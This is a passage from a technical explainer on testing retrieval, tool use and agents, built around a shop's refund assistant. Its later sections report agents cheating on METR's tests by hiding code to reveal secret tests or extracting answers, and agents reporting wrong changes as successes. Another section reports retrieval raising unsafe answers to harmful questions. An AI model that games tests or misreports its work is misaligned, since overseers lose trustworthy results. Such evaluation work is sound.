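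Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the models' weak use of evidence. The flat scores do not establish this, because scores would also stay flat if the passages contained nothing new to the models. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is search, at least for questions that draw on several news articles, and *IRB* also finds search to be the limit for frontier models. These studies tested different models on different kinds of questions, so both conclusions may be right. Banerjee's news test used only 50 questions, and in its comparison without search, the needed articles were always in the prompt. The test can therefore show that search failed, but it cannot fairly rank the two approaches.

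Irrelevant passages also do damage when the right one is present. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how distracting an irrelevant passage $p$ is for a question $q$ by telling the model to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer:

$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p).$$

A score near 1 means the model will almost certainly try to answer from a passage that cannot help it. The researchers then placed one irrelevant passage beside the correct one. Passages scoring above 0.8 lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points across seven models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Passages scoring below 0.2 did much less harm.

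In one case, a small model was asked which film features the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* only to say that people wrongly connect it with the song, but the model gave that film as its answer. A returns page that begins by correcting a common misunderstanding could mislead a model in the same way.

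Better ranking does not stop irrelevant passages from distracting the model. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the list were more distracting than those lower down. Adding a reranker, a model that re-sorts the first results, made the irrelevant passages left at the top even more distracting. Both the retriever and the reranker had wrongly ranked these passages highly, and the passages were more likely to mislead the model that wrote the answer. Rerankers can still be worth adding because they also bring up more of the right passages. *IRB* found consistent gains from one.

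*Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) describes cases in which a model answered correctly when given any one of several passages but incorrectly when given them all together. Tests should therefore use whole sets of passages, inserted as the live system would insert them.

Prompt length can cause errors on its own. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put irrelevant text between the information needed to solve a problem and the question. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still reproduce 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, but its accuracy at solving them dropped by 24.2 percent. Performance also fell when the padding was blank spaces. The effect of spaces varied among commercial models. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini did better on math problems with the padding, but Claude 3.5 lost between 39 and 68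 points on multiple-choice questions. Asking GPT-4o to copy out the relevant evidence and then answer from the copy improved its results on another test by up to 4 percent.

These results complicate the earlier comparison between search and reading. A team might raise $P(S)$ from 0.85 to 0.95 by inserting more passages. If the added length and distraction lowered reading accuracy from 92 to 85 percent, the whole gain would disappear. This 7-point drop is within the range that Amiraz and colleagues measured for a single distracting passage. Because adding passages does not always help, the number of passages is a setting to test.

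### Where the gains come from

Retrieval helps most with questions the model can't already answer. In the shop example, the pipeline's 82 percent would be a large improvement if the plain model answered only a quarter of returns policy questions correctly. But 82 percent would be a decline on questions about cleaning suede if the plain model already got 90 percent of them right.

*MatClaw* (2026), a project to build an agent for materials research, tested five models on questions about software libraries, with and without retrieval. Retrieval improved every model's accuracy, by 8.7 to 13.4 percentage points. The newest model, Gemini 3.0, scored 90.0 percent without retrieval and up to 98.7 percent with it. Older models with retrieval reached 96 to 97 percent, higher than Gemini 3.0 without it. Without retrieval, models did worse on less popular libraries. Retrieval removed most of that difference,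 as would be expected if it supplied facts that were rare in the training data.

A language model wrote the test questions, and they may have been unusually easy to match to the documentation. They also covered specialized software, not a company's private records. Retrieval should help more with private or recent facts, provided that search finds them, because the model cannot have learned them. The medical results weakly support this, since Llama-3.1-8B's largest gain on written answers came on a set of questions based on medical papers, when the documents were abstracts of such papers.

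An overall gain can hide losses. If retrieval corrects 12 answers in 100 and spoils 5, the score rises by 7 points, but the team has introduced five new errors. It should examine those five, which may share a cause. General questions might not need retrieval, so the system could skip the search for them.

### Harmless documents and unsafe answers

Retrieval can change a model's safety as well as its accuracy. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a study from Bloomberg, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Another model judged whether each response was unsafe. Eight of the eleven models showed large increases in unsafe responses with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe responses rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent.

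Harmful documents cannot account for most of that increase. Only 5.3 percent of the retrieved sets contained material that two model judges both labeled unsafe, and unsafe responses also became more common when the set contained no such material.

| Model | Unsafe responses, no documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
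| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

An and colleagues found two patterns in the responses. Sometimes a model put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a passage about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. At other times it added dangerous details from its own training, despite an instruction to use only the documents. The instruction may be partly responsible for these responses, since the study changed it along with the documents. Safety training may not have covered the task of answering from sources. Gemma's apparent safety was misleading because it also refused 22 percent of harmless questions and was poor at extracting answers.

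*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found a similar change in systems that could decide whether to search. On one set of harmful requests, the refusal rate of the small model Qwen2.5-3B fell from 96 to 68 percent with access to Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini's from 96 to 85 percent. The researchers argue that the content of the retrieved text hardly matters. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a related effect in agents that retrieve records of their own harmless past tasks.

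A more controlled test only partly supports the Bloomberg finding. Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave five open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a Wikipedia article containing the answer, with related articles that lacked it, and with random articles. Every model gave the most unsafe responses when it had the answer. With related articles, three models gave unsafe responses at roughly the same rate as with no documents or at a lower rate, while the rate rose slightly for one model and clearly for Qwen-2.5-7B. Random articles produced the safest behavior, which contradicts the claim that content hardly matters. The study ran each test once, and its automated safety judges agreed only moderately.

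These studies use the word "harmless" broadly. The articles that did the most damage came from Wikipedia, and many companies would add such articles to a collection without hesitation. A shop that sells cleaning products may keep safety sheets that say which of them produce toxic gas when mixed. Ordinary documents can change how a model responds, which is a separate danger from documents planted by an attacker.

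A team therefore cannot carry over the plain model's safety score and needs to put the same harmful questions to the complete system, with the real instructions and documents. The old results can still help in choosing a model, since An and colleagues found that safety rankings stayed mostly the same with retrieval. One exception is Qwen, which in the later study was the third safest of five models without documents and the least safe when the documents contained the answer.

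The new test should also record why the assistant refuses. When given random articles, many models refused because the documents lacked the information, without identifying the request as dangerous. A model that refuses for this reason may answer once someone adds a document containing the information, so the team should repeat the test whenever the collection changes substantially.

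## Adding tools and checking how the model uses them

A basic retrieval system searches before every answer, in the same way each time. A model with tools decides whether to call one, which one to call and what inputs to send, and it can get any of these wrong.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a customer buys brown boots and black boots in separate orders, then writes that the brown pair leaks and asks for a refund. The assistant has tools to look up orders, issue refunds and send replacements.

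The model requests a tool and supplies its arguments, which are details such as an order number. Ordinary code then checks the request's format and runs the tool, and the model reads the result. An error can occur at any step.

| Step | Example error | Error message? |
|---|---|---|
| The description enters the prompt | It doesn't say whether refund amounts are in dollars or cents | No |
| The model decides whether to call | It promises a refund without requesting one | No |
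| The model chooses a tool | It sends new boots instead of a refund | No |
| The model writes the arguments | It gives the order number of the black boots | No |
| Code runs the tool | The payment service takes too long to respond | Yes |
| The model reads the result | It takes "awaiting approval" to mean "paid" | No |

The call for the black boots is valid. The order exists and belongs to this customer, so the code refunds it. Only comparing the call with the customer's message would show the mistake.

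Choosing a tool and filling in its arguments need separate scores. In one condition of *Mem2ActBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in agents, the model was offered only the right tool. It selected that tool 94.5 percent of the time but got the tool and every argument right only 18.25 percent of the time. Arguments that depend on long-term memory are probably harder to fill in than an order number the customer has just typed, but a team that scored only the choice of tool would have missed most of the failures in this test.

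### Tools that read and tools that change things

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey, write a tool call as

$$\text{Exec}(d, u; s) \rightarrow (f, s').$$

Here $d$ is the tool, $u$ its arguments and $s$ the state of the outside world before the call. The call produces feedback $f$, which the model reads, and a new state $s'$. An order lookup leaves the state unchanged ($s' = s$), so only the feedback matters. A refund changes the state, and the feedback is a message about the change.

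A team can't test a refund tool by reading the assistant's replies, because "I've refunded your brown boots" might follow one correct refund, two refunds, a refund for the black boots, or no refund. Instead, the team can connect the assistant to a copy of the shop's database, reset the copy before each test, and compare the records afterwards with those a correct run would leave. The comparison should cover everything the tools can change, because a check for only the expected refund would pass a run that also cancelled another order.

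τ-bench grades its customer-service conversations mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one. This method has gaps too. The records may be right although the assistant told the customer the wrong amount. They may also be right at the end of a run that paid twice and then reversed one payment, after the customer had received two confusing emails. The team therefore needs to check the reply and the log of calls as well.

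### Tests on working software

In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for connecting models to tools. A program called an MCP server offers tools for tasks such as searching files or reading a calendar, and any assistant that supports the protocol can use them. This makes it easy to give an assistant dozens of tools, some of which do nearly the same thing.

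*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks using 220 tools from 36 real MCP servers. Each task offered 6 to 37 tools and required 2 to 8 of them, but the instructions never named the right ones. A judge model compared each final answer with a list of facts, and a model passed the task if its answer earned at least 75 percent of the available credit. Meta's Muse Spark passed 82.2 percent of tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 79.1 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, passed 40.2 percent.

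The researchers also used software to diagnose about 6,900 failures. In 10.5 percent of them the model made no tool call, in 10.3 percent it failed to recover from an error, in 9.0 percent it chose the wrong tool, and in 6.9 percent it wrote faulty arguments. The remaining 63.3 percent had causes other than the tool calls. The most common of these was stopping too early, at 18.7 percent, followed by misunderstanding the task.

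Models failed in different ways. OpenAI's o3 Pro made no tool call in 40.1 percent of its failures, even though the tasks required outside information. Opus 4.7 chose the wrong tool in only 1.7 percent of its failures, but in a quarter of them it incorrectly combined the information it had gathered. A team that switches models should therefore repeat all its tool tests, including those for faults that the old model never had.

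*MCP-Atlas* does not check what the tools changed, so a model could damage a record and still pass. Bandi and colleagues report that *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which has 108 tasks across 32 servers, checks the results with scripts run against working software. They point out that writing a script for each task takes a lot of work, which keeps such benchmarks small. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025), by comparison, has 600 queries for 188 tools. A shop with four tools needs far fewer scripts than a public benchmark and can probably check what the tools changed in every test.

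### More tools, similar tools and longer results

Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025), in *LongFuncEval*, measured how performance changes as the list of tools grows. They took questions with known correct calls and added randomly chosen, irrelevant tools until the tool descriptions grew from about 8,000 tokens to 120,000. Excluding one model, performance fell by 8 to 86 percent. Most of the models were open models from 2024, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems.

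In short lists, the similarity of the tools affects the model's choices much more than their number. In *Mem2ActBench*, adding four random tools to the right one barely affected the model's choices, which were still 93.5 percent correct. Adding a single similar tool lowered the figure to 78 percent, and adding four lowered it to about 70 percent. Similar tools also made the model fill in arguments less accurately, even when it chose the right tool. These results support the claim in OpenAI's guide that overlap between tools causes more trouble than their number.

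The effect also depends on the model. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) gave four models 102 simulated office tasks and a list of 100 tools. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task with the full list, while the smaller and older Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48 percent. In *ToolMATH* (2026), accuracy fell as problems needed more logical steps, even with the right tools available, and similar tools made the decline steeper. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports that expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 didn't reliably improve results and sometimes made them worse.

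A long list of tools also adds many tokens to each request. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a setup in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, or nearly 950 each. The assistant has to process all of these tokens even when a customer only wants to know the opening hours.

Long results cause a similar problem. Kate and colleagues asked models questions about data from a travel-booking service, such as which rental cars had free cancellation. When the results grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, performance fell by 7 percent for GPT-4o and about 91 percent for Mistral Large. Developers can have a tool return only the fields the task needs, but they have to choose carefully so that, for example, an order lookup still includes the delivery date.

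### When a tool makes the answer worse

An overall gain from tools can hide many new errors, as it can with retrieval. In *ReVision*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked the model Qwen3.5-397B 11,572 questions about images, with and without tools (web search and running Python code). The tools raised accuracy from 57.8 to 60.1 percent. But answers to 9.7 percent of the questions went from right to wrong, so about 12 percent must have gone from wrong to right.

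Some answers would change even without tools, because models often answer differently when asked the same question twice. A team can measure this by running the test twice without tools and once with them. If 6 percent of right answers turn wrong between the two runs without tools, and 10 percent turn wrong with tools, the tools may be responsible for only about 4 of those 10 percentage points.

With tools, Qwen wrote 61 to 90 percent fewer reasoning tokens per turn, depending on the benchmark. Pan and colleagues suspect that it relied on search results when it should have looked more closely at the image, although they acknowledge that shorter reasoning does not prove this. To address the problem, they added an action that the model can choose at any time, which starts a separate call to the same model, without tools, to re-examine the image and the evidence. Accuracy rose to 64.7 percent.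 It is unclear how much the re-examination itself contributed, because on one benchmark a dummy version that returned only a placeholder produced most of the gain. Telling the model to think more before acting lowered accuracy on two of the three benchmarks where the researchers tried it.

A tool can also affect the quality of a model's argument without changing its answer. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, gave seven models competition math problems for which code was helpful but not sufficient. Running code raised average accuracy from 37.8 to 43.3 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini gained the most, rising from 45.1 to 64.4 percent. But the models sometimes tested many numbers and treated the pattern as a proof, which the researchers call "tool-induced myopia".

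The evidence for a general decline in reasoning is weaker than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. When a judge model compared correct solutions, it rated the one written without code higher 52.4 percent of the time, which is close to even. For o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained most from code, it rated the solutions written with code higher more often. Solutions with more tool calls tended to have worse reasoning, but harder problems probably lead to more calls, so the calls may not be the cause. A decline in reasoning matters a great deal if someone will rely on the explanation, but very little if they only need a number they can check.

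Weaker models can make simpler mistakes. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (2025) describes a question that Llama-3-8B answered correctly on its own. When given tools, the model sent a badly chosen query and relied on the misleading result. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a case in which access to Python led a 7-billion-parameter model to take a long and incorrect approach to a math problem.

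The shop's assistant could make the same kind of error with a calculator. Suppose a customer paid $80 for boots listed at $100, and $60 for a full-price jacket. If the assistant adds the list prices, the calculator will give $160, and the shop will refund $20 too much. The mistake is easy to miss because the arithmetic is right.

### Repairing the tools

Shortening a long list of tools can help the model, but the software that shortens it can leave out a tool the model needs. Babu and Iyer found that models completed 83 percent of tasks when shown all 100 tools and only 61 percent when a keyword search selected five. When the software showed only the next tool needed, success rose to 99 percent and token use fell by about 90 percent.

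That last figure is less impressive than it seems. Babu and Iyer specified what each tool needed and produced, and the software used those rules to work out the next step, leaving the model only one tool to choose from. A team that can write such rules for every request has nearly built a workflow, and might do better to finish building it.

A less drastic method is to vary the length of the list. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, trained a small program to decide how many tools to show for each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1 percent of the time with these lists, compared with 87.1 percent when it always saw five tools. On one set of 370 tools, lists averaging about seven contained the right tool 90.3 percent of the time, almost as often as lists of 50. On a larger set, the varying lists contained it 61.9 percent of the time,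 slightly less often than fixed lists of five, which contained it 64.7 percent of the time. Because a model cannot choose a tool it cannot see, the team needs to measure how often the list contains the right tool separately from how often the model chooses correctly.

Developers can also redesign a tool so that a common mistake becomes impossible. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes a coding agent whose tools accepted relative file paths, which start from the current folder. The model made mistakes after moving to a different folder. Anthropic changed the tools to require the full path from the top of the file system, so the model no longer had to remember which folder it was in. Anthropic reported that the model then used the tools flawlessly, though the post gives no error counts.

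The shop could redesign its refund tool in the same way. If the tool accepts an order number and an item instead of an amount of money, ordinary code can look up what the customer paid. This prevents both the confusion between dollars and cents and the $20 overpayment. It would also help if the description stated that the tool does not send a replacement, but the model could still misread it.

Argument checks catch some of the errors that remain. Before issuing a refund, code can confirm that the order belongs to the customer, that the 30-day limit has not passed and that the item has not already been refunded. If a check fails, the tool should return a message that explains the problem, so the model can correct the request or ask the customer. None of these checks would stop the refund for the black boots. To catch that error, the assistant could show the customer the item and the amount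 and wait for a yes.

The refund tool should also be safe to call twice. Suppose the payment service pays the customer but the connection drops before it can confirm the payment. The assistant receives an error, tries again and pays a second time. If this happens in 0.5 percent of refunds, a shop that issues 10,000 refunds will pay about 50 customers twice. To prevent this, code can attach one unique key to every attempt at a given refund. When the payment service receives a key it has already processed, it returns the earlier result without paying again. Programmers call such an operation idempotent. The code has to create the key, because a model might write a new one for each attempt.

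### Recovering when a tool fails

Retrying a failed tool call can work after a brief network fault, but it cannot fix an argument in the wrong format. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) built a controller that identifies the type of failure and chooses a response. It may wait and retry after a timeout, rewrite faulty arguments, fetch a newer document or switch to another tool. It stops after a fixed number of attempts.

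In a test on 100 simulated tasks, with faults injected at rates of up to 50 percent per eligible tool step, the controller completed 98.8 percent of tasks. Simple retrying completed 94.5 percent, starting again with a new plan 93.8 percent, and a fixed sequence with no recovery 70.1 percent. The controller's advantage was largest when each method had only one recovery attempt: it completed 94.0 percent of tasks, compared with 85.3 percent for retrying. With five attempts, the gap was less than one percentage point. Careful diagnosis is therefore most valuable when attempts are too slow or expensive to repeat many times.

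The simulation probably overstated the benefit of retrying. It drew new faults for each attempt, so when a tool supplied an outdated document, a retry could return a current one by luck. Runs with this fault succeeded 73.1 percent of the time with retrying alone. In the shop, the old returns policy will still be there on the second attempt. Also, the tools that Babu and Agrawal list only look things up or calculate, so an unnecessary retry did no damage, but an unnecessary second refund would.

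Some failures produce no error message, such as a lookup that returns another customer's delivery date. In a separate experiment, Babu and Agrawal replaced correct results with plausible wrong ones. Systems that didn't check the results returned undetected wrong answers in 13 to 18 percent of runs, while the controller with a checker returned none. On faults that did produce an error message, the checker added a call to every run without changing the success rate. A checker makes sense mainly where a wrong result would look normal and do real harm.

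A shop shouldn't expect a perfect score from its own checker, because the simulation used a limited set of faults, most of which the controller already had rules for, and the main tests didn't use a language model. The researchers also compared three recovery methods in 90 trials with a live model. Every trial succeeded, which shows that the controller can work with a real model but not that it works better than retrying.

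### Testing the tool stage

The first tests should check when the assistant calls a tool. Some questions should require a call, others should not, and a few should require a tool that the assistant doesn't have. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) has two versions of this last test, one with no tools and one with only irrelevant tools. For example, the shop can remove the refund tool and ask the assistant for a refund. The assistant should say that it cannot issue one, without inventing a tool or claiming to have paid.

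To test whether the model chooses the right tool, the team should give it the full list of tools that the live assistant will have, and write cases for each pair of similar tools. A request to "send these back for another size" might call for a return, an exchange or a question to the customer. The team should separately score the arguments the model passes to the tool, using cases where the tool would accept a wrong value, such as when a customer has two recent orders for boots.

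After any test that could change a record, the team should compare the whole database with its expected state. This includes tests of requests the assistant ought to refuse, where nothing should change. The team should also rerun the plain model's test questions with the tools connected, and read every answer that has gone from right to wrong.

Finally, the team should make each tool fail on purpose. For example, they can delay the response, return an empty result, remove a field or supply a believable wrong value. The most important case for the refund tool is when the payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives. After the assistant retries, the database should contain exactly one refund, and the reply should not tell the customer that the payment failed.

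## Letting the model choose its own steps

A refund agent can get every tool call right and still fail, because it may repeat calls, make them in the wrong order or stop before the refund goes out. Once the model chooses its own steps, a team has to test whole runs as well as single calls.

### The loop

The program that turns a model with tools into an agent is short. *A-RAG* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical one for an agent that searches documents. The program keeps a history, which begins with the user's question, and sends it to the model with a list of tools. If the reply contains a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the call and its result to the history, and sends the whole history back to the model. Otherwise, it treats the reply as the final answer. After a set number of rounds, the program tells the model to answer with the information it has.

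This loop doesn't check whether the job is done. A run ends when the model stops calling tools, so the reply "I've refunded your boots" ends the run even if the agent never called the refund tool. Forcing an answer in the last round is reasonable in a question-answering test, but a shop should pass an unfinished refund to a person.

Runs also vary in length. The refund workflow always makes two model calls, while an agent might make 3 for one customer and 30 for the next. Each round lengthens the history, and the model reads all of it again. If every round adds $t$ tokens, a run of $n$ rounds processes

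$$\frac{t\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. At 1,000 tokens per round, 10 rounds come to 55,000 tokens and 30 rounds to 465,000. Some providers charge less for text the model has already processed, but a few long runs can still dominate the bill.

Extra rounds sometimes help. When Du and colleagues raised the limit from 5 rounds to 20 on a set of 300 hard questions, GPT-5-mini improved by about 8 percent and the older GPT-4o-mini by about 4 percent. But when Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, tested agents on diagnosing faults in business computer systems, the models that took more turns were not more accurate, even though the number of turns per task varied almost threefold between models.

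### How runs go wrong

The main reason to use an agent is that it can respond to problems no programmer foresaw, but agents often fail to do this. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built Thinkingbox, a test environment with 507 tasks from five simulated businesses. They sorted the failed runs of 14 models by the most visible sign of trouble. On average, in 80 percent of failures, that sign was the agent not recovering from a tool error, an unmet condition or a lookup that found nothing. Some of these agents carried on as if the action had succeeded.

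This seems to contradict a finding by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they injected faults into tool calls with a probability of 20 percent and found that most models lost little accuracy. The two results probably concern different problems. Rabanser's team injected technical faults such as timeouts, which an agent can often fix by retrying. If a refund fails because the item is too old to return, retrying won't help and the agent needs a new plan. Li and colleagues also warn that their categories describe what a failed run looked like and do not establish its cause.

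An agent can also keep searching without making progress. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends τ-bench to a simulated bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. Some models kept switching between unfocused searches. GPT-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 when both searched through a command line, but it ran 2.3 times as many commands and took about nine times as long. Du and colleagues offer a simple partial remedy. The software keeps a list of the passages the agent has read, and if the agent asks for one again, it returns a short note instead of the text.

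The opposite fault is stopping early, which was the most common fault in *MCP-Atlas* apart from those in the tool calls themselves. An agent can also settle on the wrong goal. In one of the bank's cases, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules and the card's history mean the agent must cancel it. Shi and colleagues found that some models committed too soon to their first idea of what a customer needed. An agent that did so here could fail the task even if it froze the card without error.

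The failure most likely to escape notice is a wrong change that the agent reports as a success. Such changes made up 10 percent of failures in Thinkingbox on average, but their share differed greatly between models with similar overall scores. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 65.4 percent, yet wrong changes accounted for 2.0 percent of Opus 5's failures and 8.3 percent of GPT-5.4's. That is roughly 70 wrong changes per 10,000 runs for Opus 5 and 290 for GPT-5.4. The true numbers could be higher, because a run in the tool-error category may also have left a record wrong.

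### Fixed pipelines and agents on the same task

Du and colleagues compared agents with fixed retrieval on five sets of questions. Three sets (MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA) need facts from several documents, and the other two cover a medical collection and a set of novels. The simplest agent had one tool, a search by meaning. A fuller version could also search by keyword, and its searches returned only the matching sentences, so the agent could choose which passages to read in full. The fixed methods included a plain search that fetched five passages and six designs that were more elaborate, using maps of linked facts or fixed sequences of model calls. All the scores below are for GPT-5-mini, and another model judged the answers.

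| Questions | No search | One fixed search | Best elaborate fixed method | Agent, one tool | Agent, three tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 35.8% | 52.8% | 62.4% | 66.2% | 74.1% |
| HotpotQA | 63.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 90.8% | 94.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 51.3% | 50.2% | 87.2% | 70.6% | 89.7% |
| Medical | 90.5% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 92.7% | 93.1% |
| Novels | 45.1% | 70.6% | 77.1% | 80.4% | 85.3% |

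The one-tool agent beat the plain search on every set, by 7 to 20 points. It also retrieved 4 to 10 times as many tokens, so some of its advantage may come from reading more. The three-tool agent is better evidence that the loop helps, because on most of the sets it retrieved about as much text as the plain search, or less. This comparison still doesn't control for total token use, because the count includes only text retrieved from the documents, not the model's reasoning or its repeated reading of the history.

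The test questions favor agents. When an answer depends on several documents, the first search often reveals what to search for next, and a fixed pipeline cannot use that information. The gains are much smaller where the model already knows the subject. On the medical questions, the three-tool agent scored less than 3 points above GPT-5-mini with no search, and plain search lowered the model's score. A searching agent should add little for a shop whose customers mostly ask about one returns policy.

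The agent's advantage also depends on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, the one-tool agent's lead over plain search shrank to between 1.5 and 9.7 points, and one of the elaborate fixed methods beat even the three-tool agent on two of the five sets. So a team that rejected agents after testing an older model has a reason to test them again.

Du and colleagues also read 100 wrong answers from each of several runs. When GPT-4o-mini used the plain search, 27 to 36 percent of the errors occurred because a single search missed a fact that was in the collection. With GPT-5-mini and the agent, most errors were in the chain of reasoning, and the most common was being distracted by other information after reading the right passage. The loop seems to have fixed many of the search errors but not the reading errors, although this is uncertain because the model also changed. They also found that 14 to 23 percent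 of the plain search's supposed errors were correct answers that the judge model had marked wrong.

The best-known case of a fixed pipeline beating agents comes from coding. *Agentless* (2024) describes a system that found the part of the program to change, wrote a repair and checked the result, always in that order, so the model never chose what to do next. The system fixed 96 of the 300 real software problems in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, at about $0.70 each. No open-source agent did better at the time, and OpenAI adopted the pipeline to show how well GPT-4o and its o1 models could code. *Agentless* attributes the agents' poor results partly to the limited abilities of the models then available.

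Agents have since become the normal way to test models on this kind of work. Terminal-Bench 3.0, a 2026 benchmark of 74 tasks, lists results for models running inside agent products such as Codex and Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest score, at 34.4 percent. These results show what developers now choose to build, but not how a three-phase pipeline would do with the same model. Du and colleagues saw larger gains with the stronger model, so it is plausible that agents have overtaken pipelines in coding too. But their evidence is about search, so a team with a well-defined coding job could reasonably test a pipeline first.

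### The same task twenty times

Most of these comparisons use average success. Li and colleagues ran every Thinkingbox task 20 times, and the models differed far more in the share of tasks they solved on all 20 runs than in average success. The last column divides the rate of success on all attempts by average success. This measure comes from *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ-bench in Southeast Asian languages.

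| Model | Average success | Success on all 20 attempts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.21 |

Qwen solved 89.4 percent of the tasks at least once but only about 11 percent every time. On the 78 percent it solved only sometimes, a customer's result would depend on luck. Kimi-K3 had the highest average on the shop's tasks (82.2 percent, against 80.7 for Opus 5), so a shop choosing by that average would pick it, although it was much less dependable across all five businesses. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customer, whose replies can differ between attempts, but real customers vary more.

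Average success rates also vary widely from one business to another. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69 percent of runs in the shop and 8 percent in car insurance. A published score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform at a company with different rules, even if the tools look similar.

The simulated bank in *τ-Knowledge* is harder still. Tasks need an average of 19 documents and 10 tool calls, and the agent has to discover some of its tools by reading about them. The best system solved 25.5 percent of tasks on one attempt, and none solved more than 13.4 percent on all four attempts. Supplying the necessary documents raised the best average only to 39.7 percent, so search was not the only difficulty. Artificial Analysis has since reported 51.3 percent for Qwen3.8 Max on the banking test, about double the earlier best, but that figure doesn't show whether success on every attempt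 has risen as fast.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task in a cleaned set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and in GAIA, a set of 165 general research tasks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, while a combined score for reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

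So consistency has not kept pace with average success on these tests, but part of the gap comes from the definition. If an agent succeeds in a share $s$ of its runs on a task, the paper's score for outcome consistency on that task works out as

$$1-4s(1-s),$$

and the overall score is the average across tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and it scores 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose a new model solves a task in three runs out of five that the old model never solved. Its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.04, although most people would prefer the new model. Pass^k avoids this problem, because it gives no credit for failing every time.

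The best recent models also look better than the paper's summary suggests, at least on short customer-service tasks. The research group's results page, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, reports 79.5 percent accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.83. An agent with a 79.5 percent chance of success on every task would average a consistency of only about 0.48 over five runs, so GPT-5.5 must have had the same outcome on most tasks in every run. This is encouraging, but the result covers only 26 tasks and one agent design, so it doesn't justify skipping repeated runs.

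### What a time horizon leaves out

METR's time horizons are the most widely used measure of how long a task an agent can manage. The headline figure is the task length at which an agent succeeds 50 percent of the time, a success rate no shop would accept for refunds. Under its usual rules, METR (2026) estimated this horizon at 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons in METR's 2025 data still holds, the model's 80 percent horizon is only about two to three hours.

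Even the 11.3-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR does not trust its current tasks to measure the longest horizons, so the estimates become less precise as models improve.

The other limit is cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them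 gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Estimates for the same model on the same tasks therefore differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on the scoring rule. METR adds that the wording of the prompt and task instructions may affect how often a model cheats. A shop could have the same problem on a small scale. If its test passes any run that ends with the order marked "refunded", and the agent has a tool that edits order notes and statuses, the agent can pass without moving any money. The team should decide how to score such runs before it sees the results, and report how many there were.

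### Agents in use

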